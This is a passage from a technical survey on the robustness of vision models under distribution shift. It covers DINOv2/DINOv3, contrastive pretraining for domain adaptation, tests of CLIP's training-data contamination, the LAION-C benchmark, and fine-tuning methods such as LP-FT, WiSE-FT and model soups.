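*DINOv2* (2023) combined DINO's loss with a second loss on patches. The student receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict the teacher's output for those patches rather than their pixels. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the largest DINOv2 model scored 75.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 63.8% for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. It scored lower than OpenCLIP on the renditions in ImageNet-R (78.8% against 87.8%) and on sketches (62.5% against 66.4%).

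*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) scaled this approach from 1.1 billion to 6.7 billion parameters. The training data included about 1.7 billion images selected from a pool of 17 billion public Instagram images, images retrieved for their similarity to existing datasets, and some full datasets. Long training kept improving classification but made the patch features worse for tasks such as segmentation. An additional loss, called Gram anchoring, corrected this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. Gram anchoring had little effect on most whole-image tests.

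To test robustness, Siméoni and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's training images. Freezing the weights avoids the loss of robustness that fine-tuning can cause. They chose the classifier's settings using ImageNet's validation set and applied it unchanged to the shifted test sets. They set image sizes so that every model processed 1,024 patches per image.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (lower is better) |
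|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
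| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

The ViT-22B results come from a slightly different protocol, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. DINOv3 is close to the best text-trained models on every natural shift and has the lowest error on corruptions, so captions don't seem necessary for this level of robustness. Its gain over DINOv2 is also much larger on shifted images (12.6 points on ObjectNet) than on the reference set (1.1 points on ImageNet).

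That pattern looks like effective robustness, but the models have different training data, so comparing them against a single ImageNet reference can be misleading. ImageNet images, without their labels, made up 10% of DINOv3's training batches. Its many web images may also include the kinds of image used in the tests (domain contamination), so the scores don't show how DINOv3 would handle a kind of image that was absent from its training.

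### Objective, data or size?

Most published comparisons of pretraining methods change several things at once. Englert and Dubbelman point out that the original DINOv2 had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images, while a representative MAE had 304 million parameters and was trained on 1.28 million images. The two also differed in patch size, batch size and number of updates, so a difference in their scores can't be attributed to the pretraining objective alone.

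*DINOv2* includes one comparison in which both models were pretrained only on ImageNet. A DINO model scored 23.9% on ImageNet-A and 25.5% on sketches, compared with 10.2% and 21.9% for an MAE model. DINO did better with a much smaller network, which suggests that the objective matters. But DINO's patches were 8 pixels wide instead of 14, so it processed about three times as many per image. Testing with a linear classifier also favours DINO, because much of what MAE learns becomes useful only after fine-tuning.

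The effect of size is easier to see within the DINOv2 family, where all the models used the same dataset. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.5% on ImageNet and from 53.7% to 78.8% on ImageNet-R. The smaller models learned by imitating the largest one, so the comparison isn't quite the same as training each size from scratch. Size alone doesn't guarantee accuracy on shifted images. Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter network trained with the DINOv2 method on uncurated images, did worse than the much smaller DINOv2 on every shifted test in the table except ObjectNet.

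Siméoni and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly by training with the same method on four sets of images for 200,000 steps.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pool | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Selection balanced by clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Images similar to those in existing datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Choosing images similar to existing datasets mainly improved accuracy on ImageNet, whereas balancing them across many kinds of image mainly improved accuracy on ObjectNet. This makes sense if variety improves robustness, but the differences are only about two points, and ObjectNet is the only test of distribution shift in the comparison. Curation probably explains little of DINOv3's advantage over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, since even the model trained on the uncurated pool scored above DINOv2's 66.4%. The larger network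 and longer training are more likely causes, but no experiment in the study separates their effects.

### Transferring labels without merging the domains

Pretraining can also serve as domain adaptation if the unlabelled images include some from the target domain. DANN and CORAL are designed to make the source and target domains indistinguishable in feature space. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones et al., 2022) argues that contrastive pretraining can instead leave the domains far apart while arranging the classes the same way in both.

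Their example has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. Cropping and colour distortion sometimes make two of these images look alike. A small crop of a clock photograph might resemble part of a clock sketch, for instance. Let α be the strength of this connection between images of the same class in different domains, β between different classes in the same domain, and γ between images that differ in both. Let ρ be the connection of an image with itself. Shen and colleagues analyse a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to solve exactly,

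L = −2·E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²],

where φ gives the features, x and x⁺ are views of one image, and x and x′ are two random images. A network with three features minimises this loss by learning the three strongest patterns of connection. The strongest is the same for all four images and so tells them nothing apart. The other two features come from the following three patterns. The last column uses invented values of ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 1.

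| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 10 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 |

The network learns the domain and class patterns and drops the mixed one. Only the class feature varies among the sketches, so a classifier trained on them uses that feature and also classifies the photographs correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photographs perfectly, but the classifier does not use it.

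If the values of α and γ are swapped, so that clock photographs resemble butterfly sketches more than clock sketches, the class pattern has a strength of 4 and the mixed pattern 8, so the network drops the class pattern. The mixed feature separates the two sketches just as well, but it has the opposite sign on the photographs, so the classifier mislabels both. Transfer therefore depends on α and β both being larger than γ, meaning that an alteration should be less likely to change both class and domain than just one. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version for many classes and randomly generated connections.

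They then compared contrastive pretraining with DANN on real images. Both methods used the same data, except on the last pair of datasets, where the pretrained model was a published SimCLR network. DomainNet contains domains such as photographs and sketches, and its figure is an average over 12 pairs of domains. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the source and target contain different subtypes of each class.

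| Training | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only, strong augmentation | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| DANN, usual augmentation | 38.4% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| DANN, strong augmentation | 45.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Contrastive pretraining, strong augmentation | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 75.4% |

On DomainNet, pretraining beats DANN by more than 6 points when DANN is trained without the same augmentation, but DANN is slightly ahead when trained with it. Augmentation therefore explains the whole advantage on DomainNet. It explains only part of the advantage on Living-17 and almost none on Entity-30. Pretraining can also use unlabelled images from additional domains, which raised its DomainNet average to 51.7%, though DANN was trained without these extra images.

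The features behaved much as the theory predicts. On DomainNet, a classifier distinguishing two domains within one class misclassified 7.5% of images with the contrastive features and 13.6% with DANN's. The domains were thus easier to tell apart after contrastive pretraining, although target accuracy was about the same. The directions that separated classes were also nearly perpendicular to those that separated domains. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

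Shen and colleagues tested the effect of connections between domains most directly. They pretrained on only the Living-17 images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removed the images most likely to link the two domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random selections of the same size.

The required connections don't always exist. Qu and Xie (*Connect Later*, 2024) found that contrastive pretraining raised accuracy on new hospitals in Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4%, but raised macro F1 on new cameras in iWildCam only from 30.4% to 31.2%. They estimated how strongly two groups of altered images were connected by training a classifier to tell them apart and using its error rate as the measure.

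| Dataset | α (same class, different domain) | β (different class, same domain) | γ (both different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

Camelyon17 meets the condition, but iWildCam doesn't, because its γ is very slightly larger than its β. Even so, in the example with four images, a classifier would still label the photographs correctly as long as α is larger than γ. These estimates fit the difference between the datasets but don't prove what causes it.

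As a remedy, Qu and Xie keep the general alterations for pretraining and use targeted augmentation during fine-tuning, such as pasting animals onto new backgrounds or varying the tissue stains. On both image datasets and two astronomy tasks, this combination did better than either pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning or targeted augmentation without pretraining. Cropping can't easily replace the scene behind an animal, so a developer who knows the background will change still has to vary it in the training images.

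### Learning from noisy images

Some collections contain no clean images. Radar images and low-dose medical scans, for example, can be noisy from the start. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well DINOv2's training method learns from such data by adding random noise to all of ImageNet. The noise had a standard deviation as large as the full range of pixel values, which made many pictures almost unrecognisable. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 79.0% with clean training and test images to 51.0% with noisy ones.

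Their remedy is a curriculum, a schedule that begins with easier images:

1. Train a denoiser on the noisy images, without any clean examples.
2. Pretrain the network on the denoised images for 30 epochs, or passes through the dataset.
3. Restart the learning schedule and train on the original noisy images for 70 epochs.

After this, the network can process noisy images directly, and the denoiser is no longer needed. A stronger version adds a second, frozen teacher that was trained only on denoised images. For each noisy crop, the student also learns to match this teacher's output on the denoised version of the same crop.

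| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images throughout | 51.0% | 61.6% |
| Curriculum | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Curriculum with frozen teacher | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Denoised images throughout | 57.2% | 64.1% |

The method in the last row used the denoiser on the noisy test images as well. For the version with the frozen teacher, a separate comparison in the study gives 54.9% on noisy images instead of 55.8%. That version's higher accuracy on clean images suggests that the network learned more than how to handle one kind of noise, and that denoising removes some useful detail along with the noise.

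Part of the benefit is faster learning. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes and the same noise setting, the stronger curriculum was ahead of ordinary training by 18.8 points after 200 epochs but by only 2.8 after 1,000. The frozen teacher also needed additional training of its own, so the comparison doesn't hold computation constant. The improvement came from preparing the network for heavy noise, and DINOv2's objective alone did not make it robust to that noise. The noisy test images had the same type and level of noise as the training images, so the results are little evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

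## Do models trained on web-scale data generalise to new domains, or have they already seen them?

A model pretrained on web images may do well on a sketch test because it can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, or because its training data contained many sketches. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They have mostly studied this question with CLIP, because they can retrain it on public image-text pairs after removing particular kinds of image.

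### How CLIP learns, and its 2021 result

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together to match images with their texts. For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every image i and every text j. Training minimises

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i { ln[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)] + ln[exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ)] }.

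The first logarithm is for picking the right text for image i, and the second is for picking the right image for text i. This is the InfoNCE loss from contrastive learning, with a text in place of the second view. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong texts. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict each text word by word. Predicting the words without their order was three times as efficient, and matching whole texts was four times as efficient again. To make the dataset broad, they collected the 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

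Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. The researchers reasoned that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't have learned correlations that hold only there. They cautioned that CLIP could still exploit correlations found in both its training data and the tests, and that its large dataset or its training on captions might explain the result.

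CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest accuracy gain they detected from overlap was 0.6 percentage points. But this check only detects copies, so it can't establish that a domain is new to the model. For example, the model could have trained on a million sketches without seeing any of the sketches in a test set.

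### Captions or images?

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text descriptions CLIP uses at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments, including those of Taori and colleagues, had shown that it doesn't change effective robustness.

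To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, which already had class labels. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels. Both showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

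A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does look robust, but removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took a network trained with SimCLR on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The text was used only to label these images, through a simple search for class names. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

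The last two candidate explanations, class descriptions and contrastive losses, also failed. In more than a hundred tests, changing the class descriptions never raised effective robustness more than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses did. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. They measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the only reference, which tends to overstate the robustness of models trained on other data. This weakens their comparisons between datasets, but not their comparison of captions with labels, because both models were trained on the same images. Their conclusion also doesn't settle whether varied images teach a model to cope with new styles or the web data already contains the styles in the tests.

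### Removing near-duplicates

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation, that CLIP has already seen similar images, by deleting the training images most similar to the test images. They began with 199 million images from LAION and measured similarity as the cosine similarity between CLIP features. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. Sketches of common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often duplicated, so this correlation doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher accuracy.

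For a more direct test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the ImageNet training image closest to each test image, then deleted every LAION image that was even closer to it. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted all LAION images whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some test sets, but overall accuracy stayed high. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data can't fully explain CLIP's results.

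This procedure removes images that resemble particular test images, but it can leave other images in the same style. Applying it to six test sets at once left 187 million images. Several of the same researchers later found that at least 6.4% of these, or about 12 million, were clearly sketches, paintings or other renditions.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report that count in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, where they aimed to eliminate domain contamination by removing every rendition from the training data.

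The researchers first labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They labelled mixed or unclear images "ambiguous". They used 13,000 of the labelled images to train domain classifiers and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. At this threshold, the classifier for natural images found only 41% of the natural images, but the researchers accepted this loss to keep renditions out. They used the classifiers to build LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and a separate set of 16 million renditions.

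The test sets also needed cleaning. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, only 859 were clear renditions. The researchers filtered the test sets with the same classifiers, then trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on four datasets of equal size. One dataset held the natural images, and the other three were controls. The first control was a random sample of LAION. In the second and third, renditions replaced 13 million and 16 million of the natural images.

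| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, although they were slightly more accurate on natural images. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images that the natural set excluded, so this comparison alone does not show that the missing renditions caused the drop. In the mixed sets, however, adding clear renditions to natural images was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

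Models trained only on natural images showed some transfer to renditions, scoring above the 0.5% or less expected from random guessing on tests with at least 200 classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On most rendition tests, though, models trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples, and this ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million images.

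Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appeared in each set, so the natural and rendition sets probably differ in content as well as style. But the similar scores on natural tests suggest that missing objects weren't the main problem. On the photographs of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as the other LAION models. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings, but not its results on new photographs.

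### Which other images help?

Removing all renditions at once also removes variety. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by starting with mostly natural images with captions and adding other styles one group at a time: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images, which are very simple line drawings. They kept the training sets comparable in size and, for sketches, always tested on the same group of classes.

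| Images added to the natural ones | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes in the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on varied styles helped even when the test style wasn't among them, so CLIP can generalise to a new domain to some extent. Training on sketches of other objects sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut, in which the model learns that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. When they used sketches of classes that weren't possible answers, so that this shortcut could no longer produce a wrong answer, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This closed about 70% of the gap between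 training on natural images alone and training on sketches of the test classes.

This could explain the results of the near-duplicate experiment. LAION still contained many sketches after the deletions, along with photographs of the objects in the tests, and a model could combine the two. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say it needs further analysis.

Variety didn't help with every style. A model trained on quickdraw images of some classes recognised 50.7% of quickdraw images from those classes but only 1.7% from other classes. Inside the network, quickdraw images shared fewer features with the other styles, which may explain the failure but doesn't prove what caused it. In the same study, CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles, which complicates the case against captions. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richer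 information in captions may be responsible. Their training sets had about half a million to 10 million images, far fewer than LAION.

### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Another way to test a web-trained model is to create images it is unlikely to have seen. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions and applied them to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Each distortion has five intensities, and at the strongest, either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing scores about 6%. With 273 photographs per category, the benchmark has just over 131,000 images.

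Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. In each trial, a person in a darkened room saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category, with a small bonus for high accuracy. Each person completed 600 trials (11,400 in total) after a warm-up with different distortions. The table averages over the five intensities and gives the best score among the models that the paper lists separately.

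| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
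| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best models were far ahead of people on three distortions, slightly ahead on vertical lines, level on glitched images and behind on mosaics. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, compared with 67.5% for the best model overall. The comparison with people somewhat favours the models, since the best score comes from a large collection of models, while only about six people took each test because each person saw only two distortions.

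It is harder to establish how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues measured the distances between image sets in CLIP's feature space and found that LAION-C was further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40). But photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, so although these distortions are rare in web data, they may not be absent.

To check whether scores were low because the distortions had destroyed the picture, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. At the strongest level of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The images therefore still contain enough information to identify most objects, and the original errors were mainly failures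 to generalise. These gains don't show that the fine-tuned model is robust, because it was trained on the same distortions used in the test. Li and colleagues think it probably relies on features that people don't use.

High accuracy also didn't mean that models saw the images as people do. Li and colleagues measured error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose a model is right on 70% of images and a person on 60%. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If they actually agree on 72%, κ is 0.39. The values for the tested models were no higher than about 0.45, where 1 would mean errors on exactly the same images. No two people classified the same image, so the study can't show how far people agree with one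 another on this test.

Some of the difference probably comes from the background. At the third of the five intensities, stickers already cover 86% of the object, but some models can still use the visible parts of the scene. That helps when boats are on water, as they usually are in ImageNet, but not when the context changes.

### Why the two results differ

CLIP transferred poorly to renditions it had never seen, yet large models matched people on distortions they had probably never seen. These results disagree partly because they use different standards of comparison. The LAION-Natural experiment compares a model with one that trained on the missing style, whereas LAION-C's main result compares models with people. The models tested on LAION-C also fall far behind the fine-tuned model, for example scoring 51% against its 94% on vertical lines.

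Model size may also matter. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION averaged 36.4% on LAION-C, below the human average of 47.0%. The smaller networks in the LAION-Natural experiment would therefore not have looked exceptional on this test either. None of these studies trained a very large model on natural images alone and tested it on renditions.

The two tests also require different abilities. LAION-C uses distorted ImageNet photographs, and many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so only the distortion was new to them. The models' largest leads were on checkerboards, shapes and stickers, which leave pieces of the original photograph visible. A sketch has no photographic texture, so a model that is very good at identifying an object from fragments of a photograph may still be poor at recognising its outline.

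On this evidence, a developer can reasonably expect a web-trained model to work in a domain that the web covers well. That expectation is much less justified for images from a new scientific instrument or a private industrial process, and a high score on ImageNet-Sketch does little to support it, so the developer needs test images from the domain itself.

Tests of multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about images, are less complete. Li and colleagues tested two models from 2024 on part of LAION-C. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers a wider range of changes, including geometric distortions, watermarks, borders and resizing artefacts, and finds that large vision-language models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resizing. Resized images are so common on the web that these models have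 almost certainly trained on many of them, so having seen a kind of change before evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to it. The benchmark also includes questions that depend more on reasoning than on the image. A model can sometimes answer these from the wording alone, so a stable score on them is weak evidence that it still recognises what the picture shows.

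## Why can fine-tuning reduce robustness, and how is it preserved?

Zero-shot CLIP is accurate on shifted images largely because its training images were varied. Developers who need higher accuracy on a particular task usually fine-tune it on labelled images, which can make it less robust. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five natural shifts in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021).

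| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| New final layer only | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 4.8. Accuracy rose on only one of them, ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's own collection procedure. Effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts, fell by even more. Part of that fall comes from using ImageNet as the only reference, but the choice of reference can't explain the model's 12-point loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A.

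The loss of robustness barely showed in ImageNet accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two learning rates, one ten times the other, the resulting models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Developers usually give a pretrained network a new final layer with random weights. Its first answers are mostly wrong, and full fine-tuning corrects them by changing the final layer and the features at the same time. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this spoils good features. They analyse a simple network f(x) = v·Bx, where B computes the features and v is the final layer. For a training example x with the correct answer y, one step on the squared error changes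 B to

B − 2μ(v·Bx − y)·v·xᵀ,

where μ is the step size. If an input u is at right angles to every training example, xᵀu is zero and the features Bu stay as they were. The features therefore change only along directions present in the training data, whereas a change to v affects every input.

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the correct answer is their sum. The pretrained network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature already equals the correct answer, so the final layer only needs to multiply it by v = 1. In the training data x₂ is always zero, and v starts at 2, so every answer is twice the correct value. Fine-tuning lowers both b₁ and v, and at first it lowers b₁ twice as fast. With very small steps it ends at b₁ = 0.55 and v = 1.82. Their product is 1, so all the training answers are right. But b₂ is still 1, so for an input along the second axis the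 answer is 82% too large. Linear probing would have left the feature unchanged, lowered v to 1 and been right on both axes.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks of this kind. Even if the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random final layer has some error on shifted data at every moment of training, provided that the shifted data includes directions missing from the training data. Stopping early can't avoid this. The guaranteed error grows with

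φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|,

which measures how far the initial final layer v₀ is from the ideal one, v\*.

The remedy is to make φ small before changing the features. LP-FT first trains the final layer alone (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, probing sets v to 1, which leaves no error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and several self-supervised networks.

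| Method | Average accuracy, reference | Average accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. It lost on the two whose images were collected in nearly the same way as their reference set, as the theory predicts for small shifts. About a third of its average lead comes from DomainNet, where the training set was small and fine-tuning also did worse on the reference images. When the researchers used labels from the shifted sets to choose settings for both methods, linear probing still led by 67.1% to 61.3%, so poor stopping times don't explain the gap. With weaker pretrained features, the order reversed on Living-17's shifted images, and fine-tuning led by 71% to 66%.

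The evidence that distortion is the cause is less clear. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model they would not move at all. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, which is better evidence that a good final layer protects the features.

However, starting with a good final layer doesn't always preserve robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and the model still lost robustness. That classifier misclassified nearly a quarter of ImageNet, so training still had many errors to correct by changing the features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also reports that standard fine-tuning often distorts meaningful directions in CLIP's feature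 space, and adds a penalty during training to preserve them.

### Averaging the old weights with the new

WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues proposed, repairs the model after fine-tuning. It averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a)·θ_zero-shot + a·θ_fine-tuned.

With a = 0.5, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on average under shift, better than either of the two models combined to make it. Averaging the two models' accuracies would give only 81.4% and 71.0%. As a goes from 0 to 1, accuracy on both distributions rises above that of both original models, then falls to the fine-tuned model's level. Choosing the best a separately for each measure gave 87.1% and 77.4%, only slightly higher than a = 0.5.

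When only the final layer differs between the two models, the class scores are linear in the weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' scores. This helps if the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more accurate. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a violin a score of 10 for "violin" and 4 for "guitar", while the fine-tuned model gives 5 and 7. The averages are 7.5 and 5.5, so the averaged model correctly predicts "violin" because the zero-shot model was more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores was larger for the zero-shot model on most of the shifted sets, and larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

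No such identity holds when all the layers differ. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically gives a network no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and usually stays close enough to them that error remains low along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Researchers have observed this in trained networks but have not proved that it must hold.

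WiSE-FT may not restore all the robustness lost in fine-tuning. In a 2026 comparison using the smaller ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, *The Geometry of Robustness* reports that WiSE-FT averaged 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R, compared with 60.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.6% for the zero-shot model. But WiSE-FT scored below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R (75.1% versus 77.6%) and on ImageNet-A. All three models scored 0% on ImageNet under adversarial attack.

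Adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ_zero-shot‖² to the training loss also keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. In the 2021 experiments, no strength of this penalty matched the best results of averaging. But penalties and averaging can be combined. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights, and reports further gains from averaging afterwards.

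### Model soups

Developers normally fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the most accurate version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of the different versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out reference images.
2. Start with the best one.
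3. Add each of the others to the average in turn, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.

They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (five models) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
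| Averaging the outputs of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |

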